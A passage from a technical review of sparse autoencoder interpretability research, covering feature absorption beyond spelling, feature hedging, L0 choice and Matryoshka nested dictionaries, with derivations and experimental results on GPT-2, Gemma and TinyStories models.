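It is less clear how much the absorption score varies by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six other SAEBench measures for noise but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to measure overall quality.

### Absorption beyond spelling

Absorption rates measured on first-letter spelling may be a poor guide to rates for other concepts. Spelling is an unusual hierarchy because each letter has very many child words and every word has exactly one first letter. The tokens in the test also appear in artificial lists instead of ordinary text.

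In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extended the test to ten families of concepts with 4–16 members each, using ordinary text and activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. For each family, they trained a linear probe to recognise its members, then looked for tokens on which the family's main latents did not fully capture the concept.

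They reported two scores. Mean absorption is a fractional score like SAEBench's, but it counts at most three absorbing latents. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must contribute at least 40% of $x^\top p$. Full absorption is the share of tokens on which every main latent is inactive and a single other latent, whose cosine similarity with the probe is at least 0.025, contributes at least 40% of $x^\top p$. The table gives their results for SAEs with 24,576 latents, averaged over three training runs.

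| Design | L0 | Letters, mean | Letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 60 | 11.6% | 22.0% | 49.2% | 27.1% |
| TopK | 240 | 23.1% | 17.8% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 9.1% | 14.8% | 48.8% | 30.0% |
| BatchTopK | 240 | 32.4% | 28.1% | 65.9% | 27.2% |
| Matryoshka | 60 | 17.9% | 19.3% | 32.0% | 18.0% |
| Matryoshka | 240 | 52.1% | 46.6% | 59.4% | 22.3% |

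Mean absorption was higher for the concept families than for first letters in every row, so absorption doesn't seem to be confined to spelling. The figures are rough, though. For TopK at an L0 of 120, the mean for families was 52.7%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across training runs.

The thresholds also explain why full absorption of letters is higher than mean absorption in some rows, since the mean score requires a higher cosine similarity. Latent 1085, with a similarity of 0.12, would only just qualify for the mean score, and many of the other absorbing latents in Gemma would not.

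Some of the absorption counted in the family scores may be ordinary splitting. Suppose an SAE has no general latent for a family but has one for each member. The procedure would pick the latents for the common members as the main ones. A latent for a rare member might raise F1 by less than 0.03 and be left out. Tokens for that member would then count as fully absorbed, even though no parent latent existed. A minimum F1 for the main latents, like the one Cao and colleagues use, would catch some of these cases, but not those where the latents for the common members already score well together.

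The GPT-2 results also conflict with those from Gemma. Mean first-letter absorption rose with L0 in all three designs instead of falling, and Matryoshka SAEs, which had the least absorption in SAEBench, had the most in GPT-2. Width had no consistent effect. For TopK at an L0 of 60, the mean stayed between 11% and 12% as the dictionary grew from 12,288 to 49,152 latents. GPT-2 is closer in size to Pythia-160M than to Gemma 2 2B, so the model may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different layers and thresholds. The trends in width and L0 are therefore better supported for Gemma than for language models in general.

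Dalili and Mahdavi also tested a published ReLU SAE on Mistral-7B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 285. Its first-letter absorption was 66% by the mean score but 17% by the full score. Much of its absorption seems to be partial or spread over several latents, two cases that the original rate leaves out.

### Missed firings in practice

Absorption matters most to a researcher who wants to use a latent as a detector, for example to flag biased or deceptive behaviour. Suppose a latent fires on 95% of the texts that show the behaviour, and its misses all fall on one subtype that has its own latent. The detector could then miss every text of that subtype, even though its overall recall is 95%. If its misses were random and independent, it would almost never miss ten texts of that subtype in a row.

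Lowering the detector's threshold helps only with partial absorption, since a fully absorbed parent latent has an activation of exactly zero. Adding the absorbing latents to the detector would recover the missed cases, but researchers first have to find those latents, and a label such as "short" doesn't show that a latent also carries "starts with S". A linear probe avoids the problem, but training one requires labelled examples, which are also needed to measure the latent's recall.

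Absorption also complicates the study of circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers often describe a circuit as a small group of latents and their connections. The circuit for naming the first letter would include latent 6510 for most S-words, but latent 1085 instead for "short". A researcher could easily take these for two mechanisms, even if the model uses the same direction for both. A full description of the circuit would need a separate latent for every absorbed word.

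The same gaps could make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma named by setting the original letter's latent to zero and raising another letter's latent to its usual strength. The best SAEs, in layers 7–9, shifted much of the probability to the new letter on average, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Edits also worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. Absorption would produce failures like these, because setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing and the absorbing latent still represents the original letter. But the experiment didn't separate absorbed tokens from the rest, so it can't confirm this explanation.

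## Feature hedging and how it differs from absorption

In Gemma 2 2B, narrower SAEs had less absorption, but *Feature Hedging* describes a different problem that gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. If an SAE has too few latents to give two correlated features one each, it mixes part of the feature without a latent into the other feature's latent, because this lowers the squared error. The paper calls this feature hedging.

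### One latent for a parent and its child

Take the parent and child from the four-feature absorption experiment, with orthogonal unit directions $s$ and $w$. The parent is present on 25% of inputs, and the child accompanies it on a fifth of those. This time, the SAE has only one latent for both. Suppose that it fires at 1 whenever the parent is present and that its decoder direction is $s + \gamma w$. The squared error is $\gamma^2$ when the parent is alone (20% of inputs) and $(1-\gamma)^2$ when the child is there too (5%), so the expected error is

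$$0.20\,\gamma^2 + 0.05\,(1-\gamma)^2.$$

A latent for the parent alone has $\gamma = 0$ and an expected error of 0.050. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the error is 0.008 + 0.032 = 0.040, the lowest this latent can reach. Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so the SAE does better by being slightly wrong on every parent input. The best $\gamma$ equals the share of the parent's inputs that also contain the child.

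When the researchers trained a one-latent SAE on these data, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. The ratio is above 0.2 because the encoder changes as well. An earlier version of *Feature Hedging* gives the exact solution for a latent that uses one direction for both. In the notation of the absorption proof, it amounts to

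$$\gamma^2 + \frac{p_{10}}{p_{11}}\,\gamma = 1,$$

which gives $\gamma \approx 0.24$ here. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the latent fires on the same inputs with or without the child component.

### Correlation without hierarchy

The researchers then varied how the two features occurred together. The first was always present on 25% of inputs.

| Second feature's frequency when the first is present | When the first is absent | Second feature's component in the latent |
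|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | None |
| 20% | 0% | Positive at any L1 penalty |
| 20% | 10% | Positive with an L1 coefficient of 0.001, none with 0.1 |
| 10% | 20% | Negative at any L1 penalty |

In the independent case, the latent contained none of the second feature, but the decoder offset contained 0.2 of it. The SAE adds this offset to every reconstruction, so the offset acts like an always-active parent latent with every feature as its child.

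The offset also helps explain the other rows. It can carry the second feature's average on inputs where the first is absent, so the latent only has to add the difference between that average and the one on inputs where the first is present. This difference is zero for independent features, positive for positively correlated ones and negative for negatively correlated ones. It predicts the sign of the mixing better than the amount, since the encoder can also respond to the second feature.

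The L1 penalty helps only in the third row, where a positive component in the encoder makes the latent fire when the second feature occurs alone. The penalty discourages those extra firings. A negative component causes no extra firings for the penalty to discourage.

With two latents, the SAE recovered both features in both correlated cases, even with the weak penalty, so the shortage of latents caused the mixing. This is consistent with Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries, in which separate latents can easily be locally optimal for features that are merely correlated, unlike for a parent and child.

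### How the two failures compare

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What the SAE gains | Greater sparsity | Lower squared error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for one of the features |
| Parent latent's encoder | Subtracts the child direction | Adds part of the child direction |
| Parent latent's decoder | Stays clean | Adds part of the child direction |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |
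| Relation between the features | Hierarchy, at least approximately | Any correlation, positive or negative |

A hedged parent latent still fires when the child is present, so a recall test can miss the problem, which is that the latent also adds some of the child feature whenever it fires. For example, a hedged "starts with S" latent would add a little of "short" to the reconstruction of every S-word. A researcher who raised the latent's activation to steer the model would also add some of "short".

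Hedging may be slight when a parent has many rare children. If 50 S-words are equally common, each makes up 2% of the parent's inputs, so the latent includes 0.02 of each word's direction. If those directions are orthogonal, the unwanted part has a length of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.02^2} \approx 0.14$, and the latent's cosine similarity with $s$ is still 0.99. Hedging is worse when one child makes up a large share of the parent's inputs.

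Hedging is also worse when the SAE has no latent for the parent. "Starts with S" is present every time "short" is, so without a latent for the letter, the decoder direction of a "short" latent would include all of $s$ and look just like an absorbing latent's. To tell hedging from absorption, a researcher has to check whether the SAE has a latent for the parent.

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues instead describe hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. They rule it out for the latents they studied in Pythia-160M because the median cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.94. Under the definition in *Feature Hedging*, however, both directions take on the same unwanted component, so high similarity doesn't rule out hedging.

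### Measuring hedging in language models

To look for hedging in a language model, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text for comparison. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. Their measure, hedging degree, is

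$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\Delta d_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\Delta d_i\rVert\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of old latents and $\Delta d_i$ is the difference between latent $i$'s decoder directions in the two SAEs. $P_{\text{new}}$ projects that difference onto the span of the new decoder directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto the span of 64 random directions. The measure uses decoders because absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged.

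On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging degree fell as SAE width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. It was far higher in SAEs with at most 4,096 latents than in wider ones. It varied little between layers. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages some positive mixing.

The trend with width is better evidence of hedging than the positive scores alone. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions capture only about $\sqrt{64/2304}$, or a sixth, of the length of a typical change. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, and if both the new latents and ordinary changes during training follow those directions, the score could be positive without any hedging. The score also rises as the researchers add more latents, up to about 250.

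In one case, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent came to fire on links to CSS files (style sheets) in web pages. Of the original latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links. "rel" is also used for links to other kinds of file, so the two latents look like a parent ("rel") and child (CSS links).

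### Too few active latents

Features can also mix when the SAE has a latent for each one. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. The component was negative when the correlations were negative.

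Adding latents without raising L0 wouldn't fix this, so hedging degree could miss it. *Feature Hedging* found that L0 had only a small effect on that measure. A related post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, attributes both kinds of mixing to giving an SAE too few resources, in either width or L0.

*Sparse but Wrong* also reports an experiment with 50 features, of which an average of 11 were present at once. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Researchers often compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would favour the wrong dictionary. Too low an L0 affected every latent. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

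The paper proves that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum if the limit sometimes excludes a latent whose feature is present, because tilting an active latent slightly toward the excluded feature lowers the error. The proof assumes an SAE without offsets. In such an SAE, the tilt is always positive, and co-occurrence is enough to cause it, even without correlation. The proof therefore doesn't explain the negative mixing, or why uncorrelated features didn't mix in the experiments. A decoder offset that carries each feature's average might explain both.

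In the paper's worked example, a parent $s$ appears alone on 40% of inputs and with its child $w$ on another 40%, and only one latent can be active at a time. Separate latents for $s$ and $w$ give an expected error of 0.4, because the SAE misses $w$ whenever both are present. Tilting the parent latent toward $w$ lowers the error to about 0.15. But the example keeps the other latent fixed at $w$. If that latent could move to $s + w$, full absorption would reconstruct every input exactly. A tight limit on active latents also led to absorption in the earlier experiment with 12 features.

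### Looking for a suitable L0

To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes training SAEs at several values and comparing the average absolute cosine similarity between their decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert,$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. If two latents for orthogonal features each take on a component of 0.3 from the same third feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. More mixing should therefore mean a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

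The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, while in layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes on more than 100 tasks performed best near that L0. Most of the public SAEs for which the researchers found a reported L0 had values below 100.

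An L0 of 200 may not be right for every use. In the first-letter tests on Gemma Scope, single latents had their best average F1 at an L0 between about 25 and 100. The layer 12 probes in *Sparse but Wrong* could combine 16 latents, which may make a higher L0 more useful. The best L0 also depends on width. An SAE with 25 latents for the 50 features did best at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input, and hedging remained even at that L0.

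At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so a single L0 may not suit them all. The paper recommends using $c_{\text{dec}}$ alongside other tests, mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low. The measure also can't distinguish hedging from absorption, because two child latents that have absorbed the same parent, with directions $s + w_1$ and $s + w_2$, have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

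### Hedging in nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE trains each prefix of its dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own. This counters absorption, because a small prefix that holds a parent latent has no child latent to stand in when the parent latent fails to fire. But a small prefix is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. The earlier version of *Feature Hedging* shows this in artificial data with three parents, each with three children. The smallest prefix had three latents, one for each parent, and each latent had mixed in the directions of its parent's children.

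The trade-off also matters for public SAEs because Gemma Scope 2, a collection trained on Google's Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). Hedging doesn't necessarily outweigh the benefits of nesting, though. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on simulated data with 16,384 features. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly, but their latents matched the true features best.

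*Feature Hedging* proposes balancing the two failures, whose opposite effects on the parent latent's encoder might cancel. The balanced loss gives each prefix of size $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\left(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right),$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. The loss also includes a term that revives dead latents. Setting every weight to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the full dictionary's weight to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

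The researchers tested this on a parent with three children, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs, using a prefix of one latent. A weight of 0 led to absorption and a very high weight led to hedging, while 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. When the children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. Even at the best weight, about 0.17, the parent latent showed slight hedging for the most common child and slight absorption for the rarest.

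The researchers trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller prefix had the weight of the next larger one times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and a test of whether ablating one concept leaves others intact, and absorption stayed low. Higher multipliers did better on a related test, which removes an unwanted concept such as gender from a classifier of professions, and the researchers couldn't explain why. None of these tests measures hedging directly, so they don't show that reduced hedging caused the gains.

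The earlier version of the paper tried changing the error measure instead. With the length of the error in place of its square, the one-latent example has an expected error of

$$0.20\,\gamma + 0.05\,(1-\gamma) = 0.05 + 0.15\,\gamma,$$

which is lowest at $\gamma = 0$. Because this measure can have several local minima, training starts with squared error and switches later, a method the researchers call snap loss. It removed hedging in simple cases but failed when correlations were strong, or when a parent never appeared without one of its children. "Starts with S" is such a parent, since every token that starts with S is also some particular token. In language-model SAEs, snap loss made no clear difference to reconstruction or SAEBench scores.

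## Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries

A small SAE can keep a general latent that a large one would split, but it has no room for most specific concepts. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, train small and large dictionaries together with shared latents. The idea comes from Kusupati and colleagues' Matryoshka representation learning, which trains a vector so that its first few numbers are also useful on their own.

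*Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) applied the idea to SAEs in December 2024. A week later, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) described a version developed independently under the same name. A fuller paper by Bussmann and colleagues, with Nabeshima as joint first author, followed in March 2025.

### The objective

The latents have an order, and training uses a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths, the longest of which is the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the prefixes:

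$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ revives dead latents, as in a TopK SAE. The encoder runs once per input, so a latent has the same activation in every prefix that contains it. In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five error terms, and the last 34,816 contribute to one.

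Those lengths stayed fixed throughout training. Nabeshima sampled them instead. Each batch used the full dictionary and nine other prefixes drawn from a distribution that favoured short ones. This avoids fixed boundaries, but researchers still have to choose the distribution.

For language models, Bussmann and colleagues enforced sparsity with BatchTopK, which selects active latents from the whole dictionary at once, so early and late latents share one limit and no prefix has its own. In the SAE from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, which had 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, about two-thirds of the active latents came from the first 2,304. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection, and researchers can then run any prefix alone as a smaller SAE.

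### Why the prefixes weaken absorption

Suppose a prefix contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On the word "short", where $x = s + w$, the prefix can't reconstruct $w$. If the parent latent fires, the squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2, because $s$ is also missing. The full dictionary could instead recover $s$ from the child latent, which the prefix lacks.

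Bussmann and colleagues make this argument in words. The following calculation isn't in their paper, but it follows from their loss and from the family of SAEs in the absorption proof, where $\delta$ sets the amount of absorption. Take two prefixes, one with the parent latent alone and one with both latents. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$, so the error of the shorter prefix is

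$$\lVert s + w - (1 - \delta)s \rVert_2^2 = \lVert w + \delta s \rVert_2^2 = 1 + \delta^2.$$

Absorption therefore adds $p_{11}\delta^2$ to the average loss, where $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both features. The longer prefix still reconstructs every input exactly. If the L1 penalty applies once, to the full dictionary, absorption also saves $\lambda p_{11}\delta$, as before. The net change is

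$$p_{11}(\delta^2 - \lambda\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, for any $\lambda$ up to 2.

An ordinary SAE's loss has no $\delta^2$ term, so it keeps falling as $\delta$ grows until absorption is complete. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, full absorption would lower an ordinary SAE's loss by 0.005 but raise the nested loss by 0.045. The nested loss is lowest at $\delta = 0.05$, where the parent latent still fires at 0.95 on "short". This $\lambda/2$ reduction in activation is no larger than the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in any latent.

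The amount of absorption also depends on how many prefixes separate the two latents. If $q$ prefixes contain the parent but not the child, the extra error is $q\,p_{11}\delta^2$ and the best $\delta$ falls to $\lambda/(2q)$. If $q = 0$, the ordinary incentive to absorb returns in full. Charging the L1 penalty on every prefix weakens the protection against absorption, because absorption then lowers the penalty in the shorter prefix too. With two prefixes, the best $\delta$ rises from $\lambda/2$ to $\lambda$.

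The calculation is different with BatchTopK because only complete absorption frees a place for another latent. If every feature has strength 1, filling that place lowers the full dictionary's error on the input by at most 1, while the error of each separating prefix rises by 1. With two or more separating prefixes, absorption therefore raises the total error, provided that the replacement latent belongs only to the full dictionary.

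All of this assumes the parent latent's decoder direction stays at $s$. If training can change that direction, tilting it toward the parent's children can lower the error of a short prefix. This is the hedging described in the previous section.

Protecting the parent may also make it harder to keep the children. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues consider a family such as "fruit", in which each child adds a specific part of squared length $\alpha^2$. They assume that the shortest prefix fixes one latent at the parent direction. A latent for a specific part then reduces the error by $\alpha^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it should fire only if $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$. In the earlier example with three children and $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, an ordinary dictionary kept its child latents up to a penalty of 0.75, but under this argument a nested dictionary would lose the specific parts at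 penalties above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues call the argument a heuristic, and their simulations showed a shift in the predicted direction.

### A tree with known features

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with 20 features in 20 dimensions. The features formed a tree, and each could appear only when its parent did. The researchers trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, a ReLU and an L1 penalty. They adjusted the penalty during training until L0 matched the true average of about 1.23 features per input.

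The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing when their children were present, whereas the ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped. Each of the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions lined up with one true feature and overlapped only slightly with the others. This experiment applied the L1 penalty to every prefix, so the design worked even with the weaker form of protection.

The earlier test by Nabeshima, on similar data in 30 dimensions, gave less clean results. The SAE learned the true features on most runs, but sometimes a latent, usually just one, got stuck in a bad state. Parent latents fired slightly more strongly when a child was present, and their decoders contained a little of each child. This mixing remained when every batch included every possible prefix, so random sampling of prefixes didn't cause it.

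The child latents had small negative components of their siblings. A suggested explanation in the discussion below the post is that the parent latent adds a little of every child whenever it fires, so when only one child is present, that child's latent has to cancel the parts that belong to the others. A small amount of hedging in a parent latent can therefore also distort the latents below it.

### The "female words" latent

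The second test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Bussmann and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents as references and followed individual concepts across sizes.

In the SAE with 300 latents, latent 65 fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The closest match in the SAE with 1,000 latents, latent 66, often did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue". Instead, one latent fired on "Sue" and another on "Lily" and similar names such as "Luna". A reader looking only at latent 66 could conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name.

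Nabeshima then looked for the concept in two SAEs with about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 30. In the Matryoshka SAE, one latent's activations had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the original "female words" latent. The best match in the ordinary SAE fired only on variants of "she". The Matryoshka SAE also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", so it represented the general concept without losing these specific ones.

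To test more than one chosen example, Nabeshima matched every latent in the reference SAEs to its most correlated latent in each large SAE and averaged the correlations. For the smaller reference SAEs, the Matryoshka average was higher at most places in the model, the exceptions being the residual stream before the first layer and the output of the first attention layer. Some latents in the Matryoshka SAE still seemed to have absorption gaps, though fewer than in the ordinary SAE, and weak activations were sometimes harder to interpret.

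The references in this comparison are small SAEs, which are prone to hedging. A high correlation shows that the Matryoshka SAE preserves what a small SAE would learn, including any mistakes caused by the small SAE's size. It is weaker evidence that the latents match the language model's own features.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The largest experiment by Bussmann and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained five Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents each, at L0 values from 20 to 320, on 500 million tokens. For comparison they used SAEBench's own SAEs, which cover six other designs and had the same training data, in the same order, and the same training settings. At an L0 of 40, the results against BatchTopK were as follows:

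| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption score | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption scores follow SAEBench's method, which also counts partial absorption, so BatchTopK's score of 0.49 doesn't mean that its letter latents missed half of the words. The Matryoshka advantage on Gemma doesn't depend on this method, because *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* reported a similar gap with a stricter count, which included a token only if a single latent dominated. The rate on layer 8 was about 0.03 for Matryoshka SAEs and reached about 0.29 for the larger BatchTopK SAEs.

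This may depend on the model, though. In their GPT-2 tests, described earlier, Dalili and Mahdavi found more first-letter absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in the other designs. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most of their evaluations on a single language model and measured absorption mainly with first letters.

The decoder directions were also more distinct in Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers measured each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent's decoder direction, and the average was substantially lower in Matryoshka SAEs. They then trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of SAEs with 36,864 latents. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions, so the Matryoshka latents shared less but still had plenty in common. One would expect less sharing if fewer children contained their parent's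 direction or combined independent concepts.

Three other tests examined whether researchers could use the latents to find or remove concepts:

- Sparse probing trained a classifier on the single most relevant latent for each of 35 tasks involving professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Matryoshka SAEs did best of all the designs at low L0 and beat BatchTopK at every L0.
- Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether ablating latents can remove an unwanted concept such as gender from a biased classifier of professions, gave Matryoshka SAEs a clear advantage.
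- Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether ablating one concept leaves others intact, also gave them clearly higher scores.

The earlier post found mixed results for sparse probing. Scores didn't rise steadily with prefix length, even though each longer prefix contains all the latents of the shorter ones. The post's authors suspected their method of selecting latents was the cause.

Matryoshka SAEs had better latents but reconstructed somewhat less accurately, as the table shows. This is expected, because absorption uses a limited number of active latents efficiently. On TinyStories, Nabeshima found that a Matryoshka SAE often reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size. Training with five prefixes also took about 50% longer on Gemma.

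Bussmann and colleagues also replaced Gemma's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted the next token. At higher L0, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as their competitors despite their larger reconstruction error. The researchers suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses. This is plausible, but the comparison covers the whole reconstruction, so it can't show that recovering parent latents caused the result.

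They also trained Matryoshka SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Averaged over three L0 values, almost all the scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse. A researcher using the other designs has to choose between a small dictionary with cleaner general latents and a large one with more concepts. These results suggest that nested training makes that choice less important, at least up to 65,000 latents.

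The design showed no clear advantage on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where the researchers could compare latents with known properties of the board. It performed about as well as the alternatives at low L0 and slightly worse above an L0 of about 150. The chess model's activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is high for that model.

### The number and weight of the levels

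Bussmann and colleagues varied the design in shorter training runs of 200 million tokens. Their standard version had five prefixes with equal weights. Using three prefixes improved next-token prediction but made absorption worse. Using ten reduced absorption slightly, but made prediction much worse and the latents much harder for another language model to explain.

Another variant weighted each error term by the number of latents that its prefix added, which put most of the weight on the full dictionary. This brought next-token prediction up to the level of BatchTopK but increased absorption. The calculation with $\delta$ gives the same trend. If the shorter prefix has weight $\beta$, the best $\delta$ is $\lambda/(2\beta)$, so putting less weight on that prefix allows more absorption.

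Blocking the longer prefixes' errors from changing the earlier latents reduced absorption at low L0, but made prediction, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal worse. So it seems to help if early latents learn partly from how well they work with later ones. Sampling the prefix lengths instead of fixing them gave similar or slightly worse results.

The researchers chose five equal levels as a compromise between these scores. The balanced loss from *Feature Hedging* extends the weighting, but neither approach determines the number or sizes of the levels from the data.

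### An order without parents

The nested loss orders the latents but doesn't assign children to parents. It doesn't compare pairs of latents or require an earlier latent to be active when a later one fires. Bussmann and colleagues drew a hierarchy after training by looking at which latents fired together. In one example, a general latent for sports team names had more specific latents below it for team rankings and for headlines that mentioned teams. Such links depend on activation coverage, so they can include false parents, like the broad latent that Cao and colleagues found in a Matryoshka SAE.

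The order of the latents is also only an approximate guide to generality. Training tends to place latents in short prefixes if they remove a lot of squared error, which depends on how often a feature appears and how strong it is. A latent for a common but specific token can therefore come before one for a rare but general concept.

A commenter on Nabeshima's post gave an example in which this could cause absorption again. Suppose a parent is present on 30% of inputs at strength 2, and its child on 15% at strength 10. Leaving out the parent adds $0.30 \times 2^2 = 1.2$ to the average squared error, while leaving out the child adds $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$, so the autoencoder would probably learn the child first.

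In the notation of the $\delta$ calculation, a prefix with the child latent but not the parent latent has an error of $(1 - \delta)^2$ when both features are present. This error is lowest at $\delta = 1$, so the prefix's loss favors full absorption. Nested training therefore protects a parent latent from absorption only if it comes before the child latent. The commenter added that such extreme differences in strength might never occur in real language models.

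*SAE++* (2026), which studies visual concepts in models that handle both images and text, makes a similar point about levels. In a simplified linear version, each prefix corresponds to a subspace, and minimising reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that this subspace will match the subspace of the concepts intended for that level.

Matryoshka training also doesn't discourage absorption when a parent and child belong to the same group of latents. No prefix separates them, so $q = 0$ and training favours absorption as much as in an ordinary SAE. In the main Gemma experiment, the last group held 53% of the dictionary. Sampling prefixes only partly solves this, because a boundary rarely falls between two neighbouring latents. Nabeshima suspected that sampled prefixes still allow absorption for this reason and listed it as an open problem.

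### Adoption

The most prominent use so far is Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025 (Neuronpedia, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest SAEs have about a million latents. According to the team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, these are JumpReLU SAEs trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss, which the team chose because earlier work had shown that it reduces absorption.

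On its *Gemma Scope* product page, Google DeepMind credits Matryoshka training with helping SAEs find more useful concepts and resolve flaws. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious and say it is an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting. Their evaluations cover reconstruction, firing frequency and interpretability, but not absorption. So the release shows that a major laboratory considered the method worth using at scale, but adds little evidence about how well it works at that scale.

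The team also used the order to initialize some multi-layer SAEs from prefixes of its single-layer SAEs. Copying the prefixes unchanged produced near-duplicate latents from different layers, so the team skipped any latent that closely resembled one it had already taken from an earlier layer.

Researchers in other fields have also adopted the design. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses a five-level Matryoshka SAE, trained on Gemma 2 2B, to study how the brain responds to language. *CFM* (2026) applies the method to parts of images, with 8,192 latents in six groups that range from 0.8% to 54% of the latents.

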